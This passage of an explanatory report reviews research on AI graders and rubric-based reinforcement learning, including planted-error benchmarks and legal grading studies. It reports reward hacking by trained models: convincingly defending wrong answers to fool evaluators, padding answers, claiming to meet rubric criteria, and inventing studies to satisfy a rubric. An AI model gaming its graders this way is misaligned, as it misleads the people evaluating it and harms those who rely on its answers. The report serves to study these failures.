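The time limit is more realistic for the people whose verdicts developers use in training. Wen and colleagues note that this feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend a minute or so on each answer. Giving these users more time may not solve the problem. False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points when the reward was based on untimed evaluators, as much as when it came from Chatbot Arena. But nobody gave the final evaluators more time, so we don't know how much that would have helped.

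The reading task also may not have been a fair test of whether the model could improve honestly. Wen and colleagues list the question and the two answers as its training input, but not the passage. If the model was not given the passage, it had little chance of finding better evidence, and training strongly encouraged it to invent some.

Both models were small, even for 2024. Larger models get more of these questions right and so have fewer wrong answers to defend, but they may also argue better for the wrong answers they give. We can't infer from these results which effect is stronger in current models. Llama-3.1-8B learned to fool much stronger AI graders, which supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how often people would be fooled.

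Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves may miss the problem, because they can be misled too. In these experiments, a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that training had improved the models by 6 to 14 percentage points.

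## How well do AI graders detect flawed reasoning?

A council could ask an AI grader to find the missing comparison in the night-bus memo, rate the memo's overall soundness, or predict whether an expert would prefer it to a rival memo. A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another. In recent tests, AI graders found many planted errors, but they also approved most of the research plans that experts had considered unsound, and they predicted experts' preferences barely better than chance.

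### Finding a known error

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers from AI conferences. A language model first mapped each paper as a network linking its main claims to the evidence, methods and smaller claims around them. The researchers then had a model rewrite one passage at a time so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. Some contradictions concerned a main claim, and others concerned details several links away from one in the network.

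The researchers' own reviewing system outlines a paper, rereads it closely while taking critical notes, and then writes a review. They ran it four times on each paper and counted a contradiction as found if at least one review identified it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Detection rates were generally lower for contradictions further from the main claims.

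Some of this lead came from the underlying model. The rival systems used OpenAI models, while the new one used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When Teo and colleagues ran one rival on the same Claude model, it found considerably more contradictions but still did much worse than their system.

Contradictions are also easier for an AI grader to detect, because all the evidence is in the paper. The night-bus memo doesn't contradict itself, so a reader has to notice that it lacks figures from other cities. The planted passages may have stood out too. People who examined 50 of them thought 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

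The system did far worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues tested it on papers that authors had withdrawn from the online archive arXiv with a comment explaining why. Its reviews identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar complaints counted. The other systems' rates were 2–9% and 5–18%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, although the systems were built for machine learning papers. Some authors' comments were also vague. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9, and the system's review raised doubts about its proof, but this did not count as an exact match. So the lower figures don't mean that real errors are always three or four times harder to find than planted ones.

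An earlier test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used errors chosen to be hard to find. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of papers from a machine learning conference and insert errors that undermined those claims. Each model then tried to find the errors it had inserted, and the researchers kept only those it missed. The benchmark pairs 713 altered papers with their errors.

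Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, starting with the most serious. GPT-5 did best. Its full list included the error in 39.1% of papers, but its first three passages included it in only 19.2%. The other models' full lists included the error in 19.8% to 35.2% of papers.

These rates are low partly because the researchers had removed the easier errors. During the filtering, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 inserted errors it looked for, or 53%, and Gemini found 47%. The models had an advantage at that stage because the researchers told them that someone had broken a claim in the paper. Still, GPT-5's 39.1% is its detection rate for errors that a leading model had already missed, so its rate for ordinary errors could be much higher.

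The amount of checking required also matters. If GPT-5 listed ten passages in each of 100 papers, a person would have to check 1,000 passages to confirm 39 planted errors. Some of the other passages might contain mistakes that were already in the papers, but Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely. An editor with time to check only three passages per paper would confirm about 19 errors.

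Medical referees usually found a third of planted errors or fewer, but we can't conclude from these tests that AI graders are better or worse. The papers and errors were different, and neither team had human referees review its altered papers.

### Scoring overall soundness

A grader who has found a flaw still has to decide whether it is serious enough to reject the work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge, before anyone carries out a research plan, whether its experiments could properly test its hypothesis. The plans came from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results.

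The conference's reviewers had already scored the soundness of each full paper. Ho and colleagues labelled 641 proposals sound because their papers had high average scores and 458 unsound because theirs had low ones. They left out papers with middling scores and papers on which reviewers strongly disagreed.

Twelve models judged the resulting 1,099 proposals with two different prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict one told the model to call a proposal unsound unless the idea and experiments were clearly strong. The table shows the average for all twelve models and the results for three of them:

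| | Sound proposals approved, standard prompt | Unsound proposals approved, standard prompt | Sound proposals approved, strict prompt | Unsound proposals approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |

The average model approved sound proposals 18 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the standard prompt, and 16 points more often with the strict prompt. The strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals of both kinds, but on average it did not help them tell sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 was among the better models with the standard prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one. The strict prompt did help Claude Opus 4.6, widening the difference between its approval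 rates from 25 points to 39.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, half of them sound. With the standard prompt, the average model would approve about 46 sound proposals and 37 unsound ones, so 55% of the approved proposals would be sound, compared with 50% if the laboratory approved everything. With the strict prompt, the model would approve about 18 sound proposals and 10 unsound ones. The sound share would rise to 64%, but the laboratory would lose 32 sound proposals.

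The labels are the weakest part of this study. They record whether reviewers who mostly agreed with each other thought a finished paper was sound, not whether the plan had a flaw that anyone could have seen in advance. A reviewer might have given a low score because the authors ran the experiments badly or drew conclusions that their results didn't support, and neither problem would be visible in the plan. A high score doesn't guarantee a sound plan either, since reviewers miss errors and can be more lenient when they like the results.

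To check the labels, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same material the models saw. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts judged unsound. The reviewers' knowledge of the full papers may therefore explain part of the 74.0%, but probably not most of it. Only one expert judged each proposal, so some of these labels will be wrong too.

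An AI grader can notice a serious problem and still give a high score. AI reviewers have given acceptance-level scores to fabricated papers whose integrity they questioned, so an editor who read only the scores would miss the warnings.

### Predicting what experts prefer

When nobody knows which answer is right, researchers can test AI graders by whether they share experts' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

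Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence.

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence, slightly lower than before. The 68% comes from the 65 of 353 comparisons in which a researcher was confident after discussing the proposals. The discussions uncovered some simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, but most of the remaining preferences predicted other experts' views no better than chance.

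Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark only from confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, many of which answered different questions. They estimate that another expert would agree with the benchmark on 77% of the pairs. This estimate compares scores from different people, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

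The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5 may have done better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length, but both scores come from the same small set of pairs.

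Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test.

Some of the mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If this figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would normally do better, which suggests the model consistently looked for something the experts didn't value.

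A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and apparently could not search the web. The objection is reasonable because judging whether an experiment will work often requires looking up earlier attempts. With more time, the experts might have agreed more or changed their minds about which proposals were better.

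A preference also differs from a judgment of soundness. An expert might prefer a flawed but fixable plan for an important problem to a flawless plan for a trivial one.

Models do better when experimental results decide who is right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, although the uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

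Sherburn tested a newer model than the best one in the TASTE study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A researcher who can run experiments can also correct bad guesses, which isn't possible when choosing between two proposals on paper. But the contrast makes it risky to infer from TASTE that models have poor scientific judgment in general. Some of the disagreement could be because the experts' preferences are a poor guide to which research would succeed.

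### Broad and specific criteria in law

Legal tests show how much a grader's results depend on what it is told to look for. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment for an invented case. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

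The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with grading criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis of the case:

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
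| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments and would have disqualified them for fundamental errors, including citing articles that don't exist and applying real ones to the wrong issues. GPT-4o gave all three similar marks, comfortably above a pass. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's for two of the judgments, so the disagreement was mostly about the legal substance.

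According to Karp and colleagues, the judgments also looked legally correct to the committee at first, and its members found the faults when they read more closely. GPT-4o's comments reflected only that first impression. The study covered only three judgments and one older grader, so we can't use it to estimate how often current models would make this mistake. It does show that an answer key and official criteria are not enough to prevent it.

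The criteria were broad. For example, up to 30 points depended on whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws. To apply this criterion, a grader has to work out which laws were necessary, check each citation and decide how many points to deduct for each error, but a model can return a plausible score without doing this work.

AI graders come much closer to matching lawyers when their work is divided into specific questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) draws such questions from 24,406 Korean court judgments. For each case, a model listed the issues the court had decided and arranged them in a tree. If a family claims on an accident insurance policy after a relative dies, for example, the court may have to decide whether the death was an accident, which depends partly on whether its cause was external.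 A grader then checks whether an answer mentions each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it.

Two groups of Korean lawyers graded answers to 44 cases in this way. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also handles numerical scores and more than two graders. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for models from OpenAI and Google, but only 0.20 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, so detailed questions don't remove the need for a capable grader.

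These figures may be somewhat inflated, because half of the score depended on whether the answer predicted the court's final order, which is fairly easy to check. But when Lee and colleagues gave the AI graders the full court judgment and had them give each answer a single score from 0 to 10, the graders agreed with each other less than when they checked the issues one by one. As in the Polish exam, having the right answer helped less without specific questions about it.

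When the AI graders disagreed with the lawyers, they were usually too generous. They gave credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one but had a different meaning. This is a serious weakness in law, where a case can depend on the difference between two similar terms. Reviewers could save time by concentrating on the points an AI grader awarded, because the graders rarely withheld credit that the lawyers would have given.

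The studies of planted errors are further evidence that AI graders can apply a specific criterion. Teo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the original and altered paragraphs and used it to decide whether each review had identified the planted contradiction. On papers with no contradiction, o3 almost never credited a review with finding one. It gave credit in 86.8% of the cases where a review had identified a real contradiction. Xi and colleagues combined an AI grader with a formula for comparing passages. On 253 cases where two human researchers agreed, this method credited 98% of the successful identifications, and 91% of the identifications it credited were correct.

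In these cases someone already knew the error, and the AI grader only had to decide whether a text mentioned it. A developer can use a grader this way to measure progress on planted errors. A council that receives an unfamiliar memo can use one this way only if someone first thinks of the right question, such as whether assaults also fell in cities without new buses.

### What pooling graders can and cannot fix

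Averaging several graders' scores reduces random errors but not shared ones, as with the law professors' grades. If each grader's random error is independent and has a standard deviation of *s*, the random error in the average of *k* graders has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*.

Suppose the night-bus memo deserves 3 points out of 10, but every AI grader gives it 3 points too many because it is clearly written. Each grader's score also has a random error of 2 points. A single grader's score will usually fall between 4 and 8, and the average of 25 graders' scores between 5.6 and 6.4. If the pass mark were 5, averaging would give the council a much more precise score but make it more likely to approve the bad memo.

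Taking a majority vote among graders can worsen a bias they share. The average model in SoundnessBench had a 74% chance of approving an unsound proposal. If five graders each independently had that chance, the majority would approve the proposal 89% of the time. Adding graders makes the majority more reliable only when each grader is right more than half the time on that kind of case.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of shared judgment among AI graders. This is the Thai study in which three examiners agreed much more closely where the grading regulation was explicit. The researchers also gave 26 AI graders the same 15 exam answers, along with the questions, the regulation and the official solutions.

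Three leading AI graders agreed with each other exactly as closely as the examiners did on the ten answers where the regulation determined how to grade them. This is further evidence that AI graders can be as consistent as experts when the criteria are clear.

The dispute was about three answers to a question on company law. Each reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. The regulation didn't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave the answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two thought it was good and gave them between 6 and 8.

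Of the 26 AI graders, 22 gave average scores in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. These 22 included large and small models from many developers. Three others fell between the generous examiners and the strict one. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but it did not score consistently in that examiner's range.

The three leading AI graders named the missing section in every explanation they wrote for these answers, but they treated the omission as less serious than the strict examiner did. We can't call this an error, because both readings of the regulation were defensible and the "majority" consisted of two people. But someone who saw only that the AI graders agreed with each other would not learn that a qualified examiner would have failed these answers. Adding more graders of the same kind would make the strict reading look even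 less reasonable.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing an AI grader makes this more likely. Developers often choose the model that agrees best with a panel of human experts. A model that graded like the strict examiner would agree less with the panel's average, so developers would probably reject it, even if its reading of the law was as good as the others'.

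## How does training against a rubric reward bad answers?

AI graders come closest to experts' judgments when they have specific criteria to check, and many developers now use rubric scores to train models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists uses in writing, reasoning, image and audio tasks. Training usually raises the score, but in several experiments the answers became worse in important ways. Sometimes the grader gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. In other cases it applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric had no criterion for what was wrong.

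### From verdicts to a reward

Before training, an expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. An AI grader reads each answer and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it.
3. A program turns these yes-or-no verdicts into a score.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like those above the group's average score become more likely, and answers like those below it less likely.

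The usual score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. If criterion number *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *g*ₖ is 1 when the grader says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a model has to assess the night buses, and the rubric has three criteria:

- 5 points: states that assaults fell by 17% in comparable cities and that the buses therefore prevented only about 2
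- 3 points: gives the benefit in dollars
- 2 points: explains how uncertain the estimate is

One answer mentions the 17% fall elsewhere but still attributes 36 fewer assaults to the buses. It values the benefit at $1.8 million and leaves out the uncertainty. The first criterion requires two claims, and this answer makes only one. A strict grader marks the criterion as unmet, so the score is 3/10, or 0.3. A lenient grader marks it as met because the answer mentions the other cities, which adds 5 points and raises the score to 0.8.

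That one verdict can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the only other answer in the group makes both claims but gives no dollar value and ignores the uncertainty, so both graders give it 0.5. The strict grader's average is then 0.4, so training makes this better answer more likely. The lenient grader's average is 0.65, so training makes the $1.8 million answer more likely instead. Real groups are larger, but Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single wrong award can still reverse an answer's effect on the model.

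### A weak grader and a strong one

Reward hacking occurs when a model's training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it comes from the grader's mistakes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

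In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training.

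Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training grader credited this time but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits are worth 40 points and all three members reject 26 of those points, the rate is 65%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which keeps the measure conservative.

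| Subject and training grader | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit the model had learned to earn was for things the panel judged to be missing from its answers.

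The rate can rise without the grader making more mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly awards 40 points in each interval, while genuine new credits fall from 60 points to 20 because the model has used up the easy improvements. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%. Something like this probably explains part of the increase, because the panel's scores did level off. But the weak grader's scores kept rising to the end or close to it, so its wrong awards must have been accumulating.

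Training with the weak grader still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's average score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 after 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by doctors, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. A developer who had stopped the weak-grader training halfway would have had a better model, but the training score didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal for deciding this.

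The reference panel is made up of AI graders, which may share mistakes. The researchers compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training grader about 80 and the weak one about 75. Since the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, we can't be sure the panel was right when it rejected credit the strong grader had awarded. The rates of 15–28% may therefore include some legitimate credits. The evidence against the weak grader is better, because HealthBench scores also fell late in the training run that used it.

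Those expert comparisons used answers from older models not trained against these graders. On those answers, the weak grader was only about five points behind. Such a test can make a grader look safer than it is, because training shifts answers toward whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

The researchers ran the training only once in each of the four settings, so chance could have affected the results. They did repeat the medical training with the weak grader on two larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

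A controlled experiment gives better evidence that a grader's bias can cause the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the ordinary score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. Its total reward then kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two settings, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

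### How graders give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong awards from their four runs into three types. One of their rubric items, which illustrates two of these types, requires the answer to state that in pregnancy the volume of plasma (the liquid part of blood) increases more than the mass of red cells, and that this dilutes the blood.

Graders sometimes give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some of them. For example, an answer might explain that plasma increases more than red cells but leave out the resulting dilution. Such errors, including accepting answers that listed fewer items than the criterion required, made up 36.0% of the cases where credit was wrongly given.

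Another answer might say only that pregnancy changes the blood and can lead to anaemia. This is on topic but makes neither required claim. Overly loose matches, including those where the grader accepted a related but different concept, made up 29.4%.

In the remaining 34.6%, the grader treated the answer as stating something it hadn't stated. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it credit. This is understandable because the remark suggests that location matters, but the patient still gets neither a schedule nor a question that would lead to one.

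Fan and Yoon tested how often graders fill such gaps, using 1,000 answers from training that had each received credit for a particular criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion and leave the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and left the required content, the graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content therefore made little difference to the verdicts. Some deletions may have been incomplete, so some of the credit given after the required content was deleted may have been correct.

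The weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made about seven times as many wrong awards as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Better graders seem to make the same kinds of mistake less often. An AI model sorted the errors, so the proportions are approximate.

In an extreme case, a model can earn credit by claiming that its answer meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to derive a formula in statistical physics. Its answer stated that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it a perfect score. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's science answers for such claims. When the same grader marked the flagged answers again, with instructions not to credit mere claims of correctness,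 the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

This model had first been trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric. A second model had instead been trained on the larger model's word-by-word predictions for the second model's own answers. After the same number of steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's answers, and re-marking hardly changed its score. How much a model exploits a grader can therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the grader.

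### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect grader can reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't check for its fault. Suppose the night-bus rubric required only an estimate of the assaults prevented, a value in dollars and a reference to published research. A perfect grader would give the original memo full marks, because it contains all three.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong grader. The three panel members compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel had a clear preference both times, and on 304 of these (70%) the preference switched from the trained model to the original without the rubric.

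The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become nearly three times as long, growing from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

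However, the graders without the rubric had instructions that favoured the original model's short answers. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but different ones might have produced a less lopsided result. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the graders without a rubric preferred the original model on 407 of the 718 questions with clear preferences, or 57%.

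A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one, according to GPT-5.4 alone. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics gave the model too little reason to avoid errors. They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule.

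Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that reward it for avoiding a fault carried 8.6%. With these weights, an answer that included everything required could score about 0.9 even if it had every fault on the list.

During training, the share of available points that answers earned for including specified content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they earned for leaving out unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing anything about the question.

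Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. They still matter, because the true claims in an answer don't help a patient who acts on a false one.

These are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to avoiding faults, so they can't say how much the imbalance contributed to the decline.

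Rewarding a model only for surface features can make it worse at answering questions. In a small experiment, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for the number of citations, legal terms and words it produced. Before training, it gave a usable answer to 90.0% of 320 questions and got half of all the questions right. After training, those figures fell to 10.9% and 7.2%. It was right on about two-thirds of the 35 or so questions it still answered, so it had probably not forgotten much law. The answer had to come last, and the model's longer responses usually reached the 256-token limit before giving one. With a higher limit the drop might have been much smaller, although nothing in the reward would have encouraged the model to answer.

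### Why faults are harder to list than required content

Adding criteria for faults can't rule out every bad answer, because there is no limit to the mistakes an answer might contain. An expert can write down most of the facts and steps that a good answer to a particular question needs, since their number is limited. But an analyst writing about night buses could credit them with a nationwide trend, count the same assault twice, compare a summer with a winter, cite an irrelevant study or make some other mistake. Most criteria for such mistakes would never apply to a given memo, and the next memo could still contain one that nobody had listed.

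A rubric writer who foresees an error can require content that would expose it. For example, the presence-based criterion "Compares the city with similar cities that added no buses" would catch the memo's main error. But the rubric writer has to think of that comparison first, which the analyst failed to do.

A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every factual error, including those nobody foresaw. But the grader has to find the error without help, and AI graders are much worse at this than at checking a specific point. In the medical rubrics, criteria that required checking the truth of an answer carried only 3.6% of the weight.

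Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, provide evidence about which gaps matter. In their system, a language model writes both the training tasks and the rubrics. They collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer when an AI grader compared them without the rubric. GPT-5.5 then looked for the cause of each disagreement:

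| Cause | All cases | Law and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content that no criterion penalised | 33% | 39% |
| Ambiguous wording of a criterion | 29% | 21% |
| The comparison without the rubric was itself mistaken | 17% | 24% |
| A wrong or outdated criterion, or one that allowed only one of several defensible answers | 14% | 14% |
| Invented evidence that the grader could not check | 6% | 2% |
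| Required content missing from the rubric | 1% | 0% |

One of the answers with unpenalised errors was a report on entering a new market. It treated the entire market as the firm's revenue and recommended entering immediately. It scored 0.68 and a better report scored 0.32, because the rubric's three criteria covered only the market-size arithmetic. Counting the entire market as the firm's revenue is similar to the night-bus memo's mistake of crediting the buses with a fall that happened everywhere.

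A criterion can also encourage dishonesty by demanding evidence that doesn't exist. One medical rubric required named studies with sample sizes and relapse rates, although no such trials existed. An answer that invented studies scored 0.69, while one that reported the lack of trials scored 0.14.

The table probably understates how often rubrics lacked required content. GPT-5.5 considered the causes in a fixed order, with missing content last, and assigned each case to the first that applied. A case with both an unpenalised error and a missing requirement would therefore count only as an unpenalised error. Even so, the difference between 33% and 1% is large.

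Mahmoud and colleagues also used AI graders without a rubric, so the 17% of comparisons that were mistaken matter for their results too. Dai and colleagues found that such graders tended to prefer longer or tidier answers and could not check statutes or arithmetic. In one legal case, both answers relied on the same invented state law. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders preferred the shorter answers, so a bias towards longer answers can't explain their result, but other mistakes could have affected it.

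### Does adding up the criteria cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline but attributes much of it to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential point by including easy ones. If a medical rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight, an answer loses 0.05 for leaving out the advice to call an ambulance and gains 0.10 for including two easy facts about hydration and rest.

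Researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics three times. Its average score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, which tested whether the answer made the right decision for the patient. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

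The incentive to give bad answers was measurable before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

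They then retrained the model with the same criteria, word for word, but grouped them so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group. The model scored 34.9 on the doctors' criteria instead of 26.0. Since only the way the criteria were combined had changed, this is stronger evidence about cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, but it leaves about two-thirds of the decline unexplained. The two accounts are compatible, because training favours easy additions most when they earn points and the rubric doesn't penalise padding or errors.

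The effect depends on the task. The same kind of training improved creative and practical writing, and two AI graders without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's texts. In medicine, both graders preferred the untrained model's texts. In science, one preferred the trained model's texts in about 99% of pairs, while the other preferred the untrained model's in about 90%. Either at least one grader judges scientific quality very poorly, or the two use quite different criteria. A result that depends on a single grader without a rubric therefore needs confirmation, preferably from human experts.

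Rubrics also do less harm when a developer uses them only to choose between existing answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a test in which a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 impossible tasks. Choosing the answer with the highest rubric score gave a dishonest answer on five tasks (27.8%), compared with 44.4% for choosing at random. Those five tasks had no honest answers to choose from, so this method gave an honest answer whenever there was one. The test was small, and choosing among five ordinary answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of training steps do.

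## Can rubric rewards be made harder to exploit?

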